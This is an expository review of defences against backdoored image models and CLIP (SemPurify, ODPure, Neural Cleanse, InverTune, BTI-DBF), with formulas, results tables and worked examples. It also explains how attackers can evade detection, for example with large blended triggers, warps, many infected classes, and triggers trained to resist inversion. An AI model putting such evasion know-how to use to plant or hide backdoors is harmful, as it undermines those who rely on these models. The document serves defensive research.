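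A classifier with ten very different classes can tolerate small changes in detail, since a church with slightly different stonework is still a church, but face recognition can't. Sun and colleagues tried DiffPure, an earlier diffusion defence designed for other kinds of attack, and found low clean accuracy on VGGFace2. They suggest that the generative process alters the fine features that distinguish one person from another. DiffPure also left a high ASR. Yu and colleagues didn't test SemPurify on face recognition, but tags such as "man" or "smile" would do little to preserve someone's identity.

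Detail matters even more to a model that enlarges pictures. Yu and colleagues tested one with a backdoor that makes it output the attacker's chosen image. SemPurify lowered the output's similarity to that image from 0.86 to 0.20, the best result among the defences. On clean inputs, however, it also lowered the similarity between the enlarged picture and the true high-resolution one, from 0.89 to 0.78.

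Restoration also depends on the trigger looking out of place. A blended cartoon has broad areas of smooth colour, which survive blurring better than noise does, and an image generator's training data includes many cartoons. With SemPurify, the ASR on traffic signs was 0.15% for blended noise and 5.27% for the cartoon. On Imagenette, it was 0.28% and 6.11%.

A trigger that rotates the whole picture is harder still to remove. When Chen and colleagues used one, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 98.89% after ZIP and 100% after ShrinkPad. Blurring and restoring a picture leaves it rotated, and the diffusion model has no foreign pattern to leave out. Yu and colleagues did not test SemPurify against rotations or Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers, so its performance against them is unknown.

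### Conflicting results for ZIP

Three teams tested ZIP against blended triggers while evaluating their own defences. Their results are similar for small images but differ greatly for larger ones.

| Test | ASR after ZIP, CIFAR-10 | ASR after ZIP, larger pictures | Network; share of training data poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, noise at 20% | 1.60% | 4.58% (Imagenette) | ResNet-34; 5% |
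| Yu and colleagues, cartoon at 10% | 1.23% | 15.77% (Imagenette) | ResNet-34; 5% |
| Chen and colleagues, cartoon at 10% | 3.72% | 92.98% (50 ImageNet classes) | ResNet-18; 10% |
| *Beyond Small Patches*, pattern unclear | 3.62% | 88.12% (ImageNet-10) | ResNet-50; 10% |

ImageNet-10 and Imagenette are the same ten classes, so 4.58% and 88.12% are results for the same defence on the same collection of photographs. The choice of trigger explains some of the gap, since Yu and colleagues' ASR more than triples when they replace noise with a cartoon. But Chen and colleagues also used a cartoon, blended at the same strength, and their ASR was almost six times as high as Yu and colleagues' cartoon result.

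The strength of the blur could be the cause, but the clean accuracy figures don't support this. A block of fixed size covers a much smaller share of a large picture, so a team that didn't scale the blur up would leave more of the trigger in place. A weaker blur should also do less harm to clean pictures, yet on the pictures in question, ZIP lowered clean accuracy by 20 points in *Beyond Small Patches* and by less than five in Yu and colleagues' test with noise. None of the three teams varied one setting at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

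The two papers' results differ enough to change which defence looks better. Averaged over each paper's attacks on these ten classes, ASR in Yu and colleagues' paper was 6.61% after ZIP and 20.29% after ShrinkPad. In *Beyond Small Patches*, it was 42.61% after ZIP and 38.39% after ShrinkPad.

A single team produced SemPurify's figures and chose the classifiers, the triggers and the settings for every competing defence, so the 82.57% on Imagenette is best read as a result for that setup. A defender who needs a dependable number would do better to plant a few backdoors in a test classifier, using the kind of images they work with, and measure all three rates.

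### ODPure: several corruptions and a vote

An object detector has to draw a box around each object as well as label it, so it depends on sharp edges that blurring destroys. In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) adapted ZIP to a detector with a backdoor that makes it label other objects as "person". ASR fell from 94.6% to 2.8%. But the detector's mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well it finds, labels and boxes objects, was only 30.6%, compared with 52.8% on clean pictures.

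Using a single milder corruption is risky because its effect depends on the trigger. In one test, moderate defocus blur cut ASR to 34.5%, while artificial snow barely changed it. ODPure therefore makes 45 versions of each picture, using 15 kinds of corruption at three strengths. It restores each version with a diffusion model and runs the detector on all of them. It groups boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position, discards groups with fewer than ten closely matching boxes, and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group.

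A real bus appears in most of the 45 versions, while the trigger's effects vary from one version to another. In the test where ZIP did so badly, ODPure had an mAP of 52.0% and an ASR of 1.5%. It also removed every ghost object created by a trigger. Triggers that make objects disappear were harder to defend against, with ASR between 18.9% and 28.0% after the defence. In one of those tests, choosing a version at random instead of voting raised ASR from 25.4% to 38.4% and lowered mAP from 54.1% to 45.9%.

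ODPure can also restore a trigger as if it were image content. After purification, ASR for the mislabelling attack was still 62.3% with a plain white square and 31.1% with a picture of a Poké Ball. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model treats what remains of the white square as part of the scene. ODPure needs about 15 seconds per picture on a desktop graphics card, so for now it suits checking recorded footage better than steering a car.

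## Neural Cleanse and InverTune: reconstructing the trigger, then retraining the model

Purifiers such as SemPurify and ODPure don't identify the trigger, so they have to treat every picture as if it might contain it. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, instead searches for the trigger by finding, for each class, the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every picture to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor, and the defender can then train the network to ignore it. InverTune, from 2026, applies the idea to CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes to search.

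### The smallest pattern for each class

To make an honest classifier label every picture "aeroplane", a single pattern has to outweigh the evidence for frogs, ships and trucks alike, which takes a lot of pixels. If the classifier has a backdoor with "aeroplane" as its target class, the attacker's sticker is enough. Wang and colleagues write this as

δ(target) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(any other class)

Here δ is the smallest change that sends all pictures to a class, and |T| is the size of the trigger. The left half holds almost by definition if the trigger works on every picture. The right half assumes that the trigger is small, but an attacker can choose a big one.

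To measure δ for a class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask m and pattern d that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, where x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

The expression for x′ is the stamping formula applied to a set of clean pictures x. The classification loss ℓ is low when the network f assigns the stamped pictures to t. The other term penalises large masks, with size |m| measured as the sum of the mask's values. A solid 3 by 3 pixel square has a size of 9, and the same square at half strength has a size of 4.5. Neural Cleanse adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the stamped pictures to t.

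The search follows the network's gradients, so it needs white-box access, and it must run once per class. On a network that recognises 1,283 people from YouTube videos, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early, then finishing it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random others. For the largest networks they tested, a full search could take 17 days.

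### When a mask is suspiciously small

Neural Cleanse compares the mask sizes using the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Suppose a network has ten classes. Nine need masks of 57, 58 and so on up to 65, and the tenth needs only 12.

The median of the ten sizes is 60.5. The tenth class lies 48.5 away from it, and the other nine lie between 0.5 and 4.5 away. The median of these ten distances is 2.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 3.71, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median size divided by 3.71, so the tenth class has an index of 48.5 / 3.71, or 13.1. The highest index among the other nine is 1.2.

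Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor, but only for masks smaller than the median. In this example, masks smaller than about 53 meet both conditions. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well, because the tenth class would inflate it to 14.9 and so be only three standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They poisoned four themselves, which recognised digits, German traffic signs and two sets of faces. The trigger in these was a white square covering about 1% of the picture. The other two were face-recognition networks from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger that strongly excites chosen neurons and then retrains the network to respond to it. The trigger was a square in one and a watermark in the other, each covering 7% of the picture. All six networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their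 clean counterparts were all below 2. Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged 23 people as backdoor targets in the YouTube face network and one in the network with the Trojan square.

The reconstructed patterns worked at least as well as the real triggers, but some looked quite different. The traffic-sign trigger covered 16 pixels, and Neural Cleanse found a mask of size 14.71 in the same corner. For PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs, the real trigger had a size of 576 and the reconstruction 171. The Trojan square covered 3,481 pixels, while its reconstruction had a size of 311 and appeared in a different part of the picture. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which may differ from the attacker's trigger.

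### Large triggers and crowded networks

Suppose the attacker of the ten-class network blends a cartoon over the whole picture at 10% strength. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask is 0.1 at all 1,024 positions, so its size is 102.4. The target class therefore needs a mask of at most 102.4, but clean classes need only 57 to 65, so this limit doesn't single out the target. If the search finds a mask of size 55 for the target class, that class's index is 5.5 / 3.71, or about 1.5, and the network passes as clean.

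Neural Cleanse has more trouble with a warp, whose mask has a size of 1,024. It also searches for a single d that works on every picture, and a warp has no such d. The search may still find another pattern that activates the backdoor, but that pattern isn't guaranteed to be small.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of trigger size by enlarging the white square on traffic signs. The index fell below 2 once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for digits but 39% for the YouTube faces, because a network with more classes generally needs bigger masks for its clean classes.

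An attacker can also hide small triggers from the outlier test by planting them for many classes. If five of the ten classes have masks of 12 and the other five have masks of 57 to 61, the median is 34.5, and the infected classes have an index of only 0.67. In the traffic-sign network, the test became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors. The search still reconstructed all the triggers, and retraining against the patterns for all 43 classes cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%, so a defender can skip the index and retrain against the patterns for every class.

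### A filter, pruning and unlearning

Wang and colleagues propose three uses for a reconstructed trigger. One is a filter that monitors the 1% of neurons in the network's second-to-last layer that react most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, and rejects any picture that activates them too much. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered ones in the four networks whose trigger was a small white square. In the two Trojan networks, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%, probably because the real and reconstructed triggers activated largely different neurons. The filter doesn't return the right label, so Wang and colleagues present it mainly as a way to gain time to repair the network.

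Pruning disables the neurons that react to the reconstructed trigger by setting their outputs to zero. It starts with the neurons that react most strongly and stops when the trigger no longer works. In the traffic-sign network, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut ASR almost to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but many others could still activate it after those were pruned.

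The effect of pruning also depends on the layer. In the YouTube network, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, which the network uses for both clean pictures and the backdoor, and pruning them lowered clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought ASR below 1% in all four white-square networks and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

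Pruning failed on the Trojan square. With 30% of the neurons removed, the reconstructed trigger worked on 10.1% of pictures, but the attacker's real trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender would have had trouble noticing this, because they have only the reconstructed trigger to test with.

For unlearning, Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training pictures (or all of them for PubFig, which is small), stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those, kept all the true labels and retrained the model for one pass through the data. The table also gives ASR after the same retraining with the attacker's real trigger and with no trigger.

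| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after | ASR, real trigger used | ASR, clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 98.54% → 97.69% | 99.90% → 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| German traffic signs | 96.51% → 92.91% | 97.40% → 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube faces | 97.50% → 97.90% | 97.20% → 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig faces | 95.69% → 97.38% | 97.03% → 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
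| Trojan square | 70.80% → 79.20% | 99.90% → 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan watermark | 71.40% → 78.80% | 97.60% → 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For the four white-square networks, retraining on clean pictures alone left ASR above 93%, so removing the backdoor clearly depends on the reconstructed trigger. The trigger matters less for the Trojan networks, where clean pictures alone removed most or all of the backdoor. The reconstruction doesn't have to be exact. The PubFig pattern was less than a third of the size of the real trigger, but unlearning with it cut ASR to about 6%. Retraining can adjust whichever weights matter, whereas pruning removes whole neurons that the defender picked using an imperfect pattern.

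The results don't include recovered accuracy, although training on stamped pictures with their true labels should improve it. Unlearning took more computation than pruning, but Wang and colleagues put it at between a hundredth and a tenth of the computation needed to train a new network.

Several triggers for the same class are a problem for Neural Cleanse, as two stickers are for TRIM. In one test, nine white squares in different positions on a traffic sign all led to the same class. A single run found and removed only one of them, but after three rounds of searching and retraining, all nine had an ASR below 5%. Once retraining removes one trigger's effect, the next search has to find another. TRIM can't remove triggers one after another in this way because it leaves the network unchanged.

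Backdoors that work only on some source classes, which were also a problem for Februus, require a separate trigger search for each pair of source and target classes. With 43 classes, that is 1,806 pairs. The pairwise search worked when Wang and colleagues tried it on a digit classifier with one infected pair.

### Later tests: often the wrong class

None of the original tests used a trigger that covered the whole picture. Xu and colleagues included several in 2024. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks per attack, each with a different target class, and ran Neural Cleanse five times on each. They stamped its reconstructed trigger on clean pictures and counted a success if the network's most common answer was the attacker's class. These are the success rates:

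| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Noise blended at 10% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Warp | 16% | 36% | 20% |
| Input-specific | 18% | 22% | 18% |
| Reduced colours | 16% | 18% | 4% |

On CIFAR-10, random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so 16% is only slightly better, or eight trials out of 50 instead of five. When the identified class is wrong, unlearning would train the network to ignore a pattern for that class, so there is little reason to expect the backdoor to disappear.

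The perfect score for blended noise is surprising given the calculation with the cartoon. But the noise is the same in every picture, so the stamping formula can describe it, and the network may respond to a small part of it. In *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Neural Cleanse did much worse against another fixed whole-image trigger, a pattern of light and dark stripes. It found only 11% of the infected classes for digits and 10% for traffic signs. Its verdicts on traffic signs were still 95% accurate overall, but that is easy to achieve when nearly all classes are clean.

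The scoring, as well as the different patterns, may explain some of the gap. Xu and colleagues counted whether the reconstructed trigger led to the right class, while *Isolate Trigger* counted infected classes that the defence flagged. A target class can have the smallest mask, but that mask may still not be small enough for the defence to flag the class.

*Isolate Trigger* also shows Neural Cleanse reconstructing a face instead of the trigger on a face-recognition network. A face can satisfy the objective because, if the target class is the actor Hugh Jackman, pasting his features over another face is an effective way to get the answer "Hugh Jackman", with or without a backdoor. The reconstructed patterns in the face tests changed the network's answer 99% of the time, so a high success rate doesn't prove that a pattern is related to the attacker's trigger.

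Chen and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger to clean the input without changing the classifier. They found a pattern with Neural Cleanse, then trained a generator to remove it from images. Each table cell gives clean accuracy before and after the defence, then the remaining attack success rate (ASR).

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.24% → 76.44%; ASR 37.40% | 65.42% → 63.44%; ASR 61.93% |
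| Patch trained to survive physical changes | 93.77% → 89.00%; ASR 52.36% | 71.64% → 71.00%; ASR 98.74% |
| Cartoon blended at 10% | 91.04% → 87.28%; ASR 89.47% | 66.15% → 62.68%; ASR 96.90% |
| Warp | 91.15% → 83.81%; ASR 6.24% | 67.11% → 62.20%; ASR 91.80% |
| Rotation of the whole picture | 92.48% → 72.28%; ASR 5.88% | 67.76% → 62.92%; ASR 0.65% |

An ASR of 37.40% for an ordinary patch is poor, given that Neural Cleanse identified the target class for such patches every time. But identifying the class is easier than cleaning an image. To remove a sticker, the generator has to learn what the real one looks like, and a reconstruction that is too small or in the wrong place trains it to remove the wrong pixels. Chen and colleagues add that inversion often finds "pseudo-triggers", patterns that exploit a network's ordinary weaknesses. A generator trained on those can damage useful content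 and leave the real trigger in place. This test provides little evidence about unlearning, the remedy Wang and colleagues recommend.

The results for rotation look much better, but they are somewhat suspect. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 20 points, so the generator was altering pictures heavily. The results also don't include recovered accuracy, so some of the rotated pictures may have received a different wrong label instead of the correct one.

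Februus assumes that the trigger occupies a compact region of the picture. Neural Cleanse doesn't have to find the trigger in a picture, but it makes a similar assumption, that the trigger is one fixed pattern stamped through one small mask. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor reconstructions to having to choose the trigger's form in advance. Searching in the network's internal features instead of in pixels doesn't reliably solve the problem. Unicorn, a 2023 method that searches this way, identified the target of 86% of warp backdoors on CIFAR-10, but only 34% of those on traffic signs and 18% of input-specific backdoors on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF, Xu and colleagues' own method, starts by separating out the features of clean pictures.

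### Finding CLIP's target without a class list

CLIP's image and text encoders turn pictures and captions into embeddings, and a picture matches a caption if their embeddings are similar. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each candidate label. The user can supply any labels, so Neural Cleanse can't run a search for every possible caption.

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune* (2026), a different team from the one behind BDMAE, look for the target before they reconstruct anything. They begin with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single slight change r that makes the model misclassify pictures in general when added to them. Their method chooses r to maximise the average of

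max over k ≠ y of sim(x + r, k) − sim(x + r, y)

Here y is the true label of picture x, k is any other label, and sim is the similarity between the embeddings of the picture and the caption. A limit on the size of r keeps the change small. The formula rewards any wrong answer rather than a particular one.

In a clean model, the wrong answers had no consistent favourite. The most common one was "wool" in one run and "desktop computer" in another. In a backdoored model, the attacker has already created an easy route from any picture to the target caption, and the search for r tends to follow it. InverTune therefore classifies the same pictures with and without r, and picks the label whose share rises most:

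target = the label y with the largest P_perturbed(y) − P_clean(y)

In the main example, the attacker's target was "mushroom". CLIP gave this label to six of 50,000 clean pictures and to 48,623 of the same pictures after the perturbation, a rise of 97.23 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

The paper's proof that the perturbation will be "functionally equivalent" to the trigger assumes that the backdoor moves every picture's embedding in about the same direction, and that this shift is the easiest way to cause errors. The experiments support the weaker claim that perturbed and triggered pictures end up with the same label, but their embeddings form separate clusters. When Sun and colleagues repaired the model using the perturbation instead of a reconstructed trigger, the average ASR was still 53.21%.

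InverTune uses CLIP with the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and every target in the tests was one of them. Sun and colleagues argue that if a target isn't on the list, a label with a similar meaning usually will be, such as "agaric" for "mushroom". That seems plausible for objects but less so for a person's name or an advertising slogan, which an attacker could also choose.

### Reconstructing one trigger and retuning a few neurons

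With the target known, InverTune needs only one inversion. It uses the stamping formula again and minimises

5 · L_align + 0.5 · L_embed + 1 · L_similar + 0.01 · |m|

L_align is low when the stamped picture matches the target caption better than the other captions, so it serves the same purpose as Neural Cleanse's classification loss. L_embed is the distance between the embeddings of the stamped and clean pictures, which discourages unnecessary changes. L_similar is 1 minus the structural similarity of the two pictures, and |m| is again the size of the mask.

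The reconstructed patterns activated the backdoors on 76% to 91% of pictures, somewhat less often than the real triggers. Patterns for patch triggers appeared in the correct corner, but those for blends, stripes and warps were irregular shapes that looked nothing like the originals.

InverTune then runs clean and stamped pictures through the image encoder and measures how much each layer's average activations differ between the two. It selects layers whose difference exceeds the mean by more than one standard deviation. In the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the four main stages had differences of 0.14, 0.18, 0.14 and 1.38. The threshold was 0.99, so InverTune selected only the last stage. A clustering algorithm then splits that stage's neurons into two groups by how strongly they react to the stamp, and InverTune retunes the more reactive group.

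The retuning minimises L_activation + β · L_preserve. L_activation is the squared difference between these neurons' activations on stamped and clean pictures, so reducing it makes them respond less to the stamp. L_preserve measures how much the similarities between clean pictures and captions have changed. With β at 0, ASR was 0.004%, but the retuning damaged CLIP so badly that clean accuracy was 0.12%. At 0.5, the chosen setting, ASR was 0.49% and clean accuracy was 55.25%. At 1, ASR rose to 5.86%.

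This last stage needs only 64 clean pictures and takes about ten minutes. The whole procedure uses 50,000 clean pictures, mostly for the earlier stages, and takes about two hours on a desktop graphics card.

### InverTune against six attacks

The main tests used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with "mushroom" as the target throughout. SIG adds stripes to the picture, and BadEncoder attacks only the image encoder. BadCLIP uses a patch optimised for the target label. (Two attacks share this name, and SemPurify's tests used one with an invisible trigger.)

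| Attack | Rise in "mushroom"; next label | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNets) | 39.93 points; echidna, 23.28 | 58.21% → 56.12% | 87.73% → 0.02% |
| Noise blended at 20% | 61.06 points; doormat, 4.76 | 58.74% → 53.50% | 96.35% → 0.14% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 37.40 points; agaric, 17.59 | 58.30% → 54.27% | 82.57% → 0.28% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 26.38 points; agaric, 25.99 | 58.64% → 54.76% | 96.18% → 0.09% |
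| White patch (BadEncoder) | 4.20 points; pillow, 0.58 | 53.10% → 55.84% | 80.13% → 1.02% |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 97.23 points; agaric, 2.13 | 58.32% → 55.25% | 98.36% → 0.49% |

ASR fell to about 1% or less in every case, and clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points on average. In a second task, finding the right caption for a photograph, ASR was at most 1.73%. The best competing defence in that test, PAR, left BadCLIP's ASR at 17.78%. Fine-tuning on 500,000 clean pictures with captions left it at 86.03%, and clean pictures had also failed to remove Neural Cleanse's white-square triggers.

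The comparison of clean accuracy slightly favours InverTune, because its clean pictures came from ImageNet, as did the test pictures, while the other defences used pictures from the web. Clean accuracy also fell further on vision transformers. Removing BadCLIP lowered it from 66.78% to 59.80% on one and from 60.97% to 54.83% on another. None of these figures measures how many triggered pictures received their true label after the backdoor was removed. A plot of embeddings for BadCLIP shows the triggered pictures back among their original classes, which is encouraging but doesn't give a percentage.

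InverTune's success against warps is hard to reconcile with Neural Cleanse's failures, because both use the stamping formula. Knowing the target in advance must help InverTune. The warp backdoor it was tested on may also have been easier, because the paper's description of the attack doesn't mention the randomly warped training pictures that Nguyen and Tran needed. If those were left out, the network may have learned to detect resampling artefacts, which a stamped pattern could imitate more easily than the warp itself.

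The repair depends heavily on identifying the right target. Sun and colleagues deliberately ran the later stages on the BadCLIP model with wrong labels. "Agaric" worked almost as well as the correct label, "mushroom", with an ASR of 0.97%, so the narrow margin for warps in the table is less worrying than it looks. With "maillot", a swimsuit, ASR was 49.38%, and with "bee" it was 78.88%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with these wrong labels than with the right one, so a defender who checked only clean pictures would not notice that the backdoor was still there.

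InverTune couldn't identify the target when the attacker poisoned only 0.01% of the training data, or about 50 pictures. That backdoor worked 1.30% of the time, so the failure did little harm. When the attacker poisoned 0.05% of the data, the attack worked on 65.53% of pictures, and InverTune cut that success rate to 0.05%.

When one model contained four backdoors, a single round of InverTune left three of them with an ASR between 20% and 24%. A second round brought all four below 2.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.40% to 54.81% over the two rounds. On a model with no backdoor, InverTune lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

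Sun and colleagues also designed two attacks that train the trigger to resist inversion. One of them reduced the reconstructed trigger's ASR to 63.51%, but retuning with that weaker pattern still cut the real trigger's ASR to 0.01%. As with the PubFig faces, an inexact reconstruction was good enough for retraining. Neither attack was designed to mislead the search for the target, which the tests with wrong labels suggest would be more effective.

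## BTI-DBF: one reconstructed trigger used on the input and on the model

Neural Cleanse and InverTune both assume that the attacker stamps one fixed pattern through one mask. BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't make that assumption or need to search the classes one by one. It trains a generator, a network that turns any clean picture into a triggered one. The defender can then use the generator to train another network that cleans pictures before they reach the classifier (version P), or to retrain the classifier itself (version U). Because both versions start from the same inversion method, the paper comes close to a controlled comparison of cleaning the input with repairing the model.

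### Finding the features that clean pictures need

The defender has no triggered pictures, so looking for the backdoor's features directly involves a lot of guesswork. Xu and colleagues instead look for the features that the classifier needs to classify clean pictures correctly, and treat the remaining features as suspect.

They split the classifier f into two parts. The convolutional layers A turn a picture x into a set of features, and the final layers B turn the features into a label. A mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. BTI-DBF chooses the mask that minimises this difference, added up over the clean pictures:

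L(B(m · A(x)), y) − L(B((1 − m) · A(x)), y)

y is the true label and L is the classification loss, which is low when the answer is right. The formula favours a mask that keeps enough features to give the right answer and leaves out features that give a wrong answer on their own.

Suppose a backdoored network classifies signs as either "stop" or "speed limit" using three features, which respond to the sign's shape, its lettering and a yellow square. The score for "stop" is the sum of the first two features, and the score for "speed limit" is ten times the third. On a clean stop sign, the features are 4, 3 and 0.5, so "stop" scores 7 and "speed limit" scores 5. BTI-DBF compares masks by taking the loss with the kept features and subtracting the loss with the removed ones. A mask that keeps only the shape and lettering gives losses of about 0.001 and 5.01, a difference of −5.01. A mask that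 keeps all three features gives losses of 0.13 and 0.69, a difference of −0.57. BTI-DBF chooses the mask with the lower difference, which marks the yellow-square feature as suspect.

The example works because the yellow-square feature responds slightly even when there is no square. If its value on clean signs were exactly 0, both masks would score −0.69, and BTI-DBF could not use the score to select the correct one.

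*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a different team, argues that nothing in this step's formula limits the size of the mask, so it can fill up with ones and leave no suspect features. The paper reports that BTI-DBF could fail in this way on ordinary patches, whose features are less prominent inside the network. It adds a penalty on the size of the mask, which would break the tie in the example in favour of the smaller mask. The mask will not always fill up, since the full mask does much worse in the first version of the example. But the formula does depend on the backdoor leaving some trace on clean pictures.

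### Training a generator to change the rest

With the mask fixed, BTI-DBF trains the generator G to minimise

‖m · (A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m) · (A(x) − A(G(x)))‖

subject to a limit τ on how far G(x) may differ from x. The first term penalises changes to the features that clean pictures need, and the second rewards changes to the suspect ones.

Suppose G alters the stop sign so that its features become 4, 2.8 and 3. The needed features move by 0.2 and the suspect one by 2.5, so the formula gives −2.3. The score for "speed limit" is now 30, and the score for "stop" is 6.8. The formula doesn't include the target class, but the defender can identify the target class by checking which label the classifier gives the generated pictures most often.

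The generator is a U-Net, a network that takes a picture and returns another of the same size. It can change each picture differently, so in principle it can imitate a warp or an input-specific trigger as well as a stamp.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the inversion found the right target class, using the same trials in which Neural Cleanse had often failed on warps. BTI-DBF was right at least 94% of the time for every trigger on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and 100 ImageNet classes. The mask was essential to this accuracy, which fell to between 22% and 68% on CIFAR-10 when the generator could change all features freely.

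The choice of layer also matters. On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF always found the target of input-specific triggers when it used features from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, but only 16% of the time when it used features from two layers earlier. The limit τ worked best between 0.2 and 0.3. Xu and colleagues advise defenders to set it according to their needs or their knowledge of likely attacks, but a defender who knows nothing about the attack can't tell whether the default is suitable.

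### Two uses for the generator

Version U retrains the classifier to minimise

L(f(x), y) + L(f(G(x)), y) + ‖A(x) − A(G(x))‖

The first two terms train the model to give the true label for both the clean picture and the generated one, which is also the aim of Neural Cleanse's unlearning. The third term makes the two pictures' features more similar, so that the trigger has less effect inside the network.

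Version P leaves f alone and trains a purifier R, also a U-Net, to undo what the generator does. It minimises

L(f(R(z)), y) + ‖A(x) − A(R(z))‖ + ‖x − R(z)‖

for two inputs z, the generated picture G(x) and the clean picture x. In both cases, the output should get the true label, have the features of the clean picture and look like it. Training on clean inputs is necessary because P processes every picture. Without it, clean accuracy fell sharply, since the purifier could distort everything and still stop the trigger.

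One round of inversion and repair often isn't enough, because the first generator may find only one way of activating the backdoor, and training against it can leave other ways working. Xu and colleagues therefore repeat the process five times. For U, each new inversion starts from the partly repaired classifier. Neural Cleanse similarly needed several rounds to remove nine triggers for one class. For P, the classifier stays fixed, so each new generator looks for changes to the picture that still affect the suspect features after the current purifier has processed it.

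These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with one round and with five:

| Trigger | P, one round | P, five rounds | U, one round | U, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 16.27% | 1.23% | 21.54% | 1.36% |
| Blended noise | 6.41% | 1.00% | 31.79% | 7.92% |
| Warp | 6.82% | 1.60% | 10.51% | 0.94% |
| Input-specific | 21.18% | 3.37% | 6.84% | 1.22% |
| Label-consistent patch | 6.52% | 4.15% | 1.31% | 1.11% |
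| Reduced colours | 2.77% | 2.52% | 42.31% | 5.02% |

The extra rounds lowered average clean accuracy by a little less than a point for U and barely changed it for P.

### P and U on the same attacks

The main comparison uses the same backdoored ResNet-18 networks on which Xu and colleagues tested Februus. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, P | CIFAR-10, U | German signs, P | German signs, U | ImageNet, P | ImageNet, U |
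|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90.28%; 1.23% | 92.00%; 1.36% | 93.30%; 1.10% | 95.35%; 0.04% | 68.63%; 7.90% | 70.49%; 7.62% |
| Blended noise | 89.13%; 1.00% | 91.60%; 7.92% | 94.03%; 0.48% | 94.84%; 0.38% | 68.87%; 1.41% | 71.11%; 5.42% |
| Warp | 89.14%; 1.60% | 90.82%; 0.94% | 94.26%; 0.00% | 95.56%; 0.00% | 69.36%; 0.14% | 70.35%; 3.38% |
| Input-specific | 90.21%; 3.73% | 91.91%; 1.22% | 93.95%; 0.00% | 93.64%; 0.00% | 69.52%; 9.40% | 69.93%; 5.52% |
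| Label-consistent patch | 90.02%; 1.11% | 90.48%; 4.51% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Reduced colours | 89.39%; 2.52% | 90.98%; 5.02% | 93.77%; 0.76% | 94.82%; 0.01% | 59.99%; 6.27% | 60.69%; 8.58% |
| Average | 89.7%; 1.9% | 91.3%; 3.5% | 93.9%; 0.5% | 94.8%; 0.1% | 67.3%; 5.0% | 68.5%; 6.1% |

Without a defence, average clean accuracy was 93.8% on CIFAR-10, 97.3% on traffic signs and 71.4% on ImageNet. The label-consistent attack, the only one missing from the Februus table, had an attack success rate of 88.83%.

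Both versions worked on every trigger, and neither had a consistent advantage in ASR. P appears to have the lower ASR on CIFAR-10, but the paper's tables are inconsistent for the label-consistent attack. The main results list 1.11% for P and 4.51% for U, while the table for one and five rounds swaps these values, with one digit in a different position. Using the latter table, the CIFAR-10 averages are nearly the same, at 2.3% for P and 2.9% for U.

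The gap in clean accuracy is more convincing, since U was ahead by 1.0 to 1.6 points on average and in nearly every individual test. This makes sense because P redraws every clean picture, so the classifier sees a slightly altered copy, while U gives it the original. An exception was a test on photographs of 1,710 people, in which the trigger was an object that already occurred in the photographs. Clean accuracy there fell from 82.53% to 75.54% with P and to 73.92% with U.

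So when the inversion is good, the defender can stop the backdoor at the input or in the model. U is the better default if the defender can replace the model, since it keeps more clean accuracy and adds no work per picture. P makes sense if the defender can read the weights but must not change them, for example because someone has already certified the model.

The comparison is inexact, however, because P and U no longer share a trigger after the first round, when each inversion depends on the previous repair. The one-round results are closer to a test with the same trigger, and P did better in them, with an average ASR of 10.0% against 19.1% for U. Even these results aren't perfectly matched, since P trained for 30 iterations per round and U for 20.

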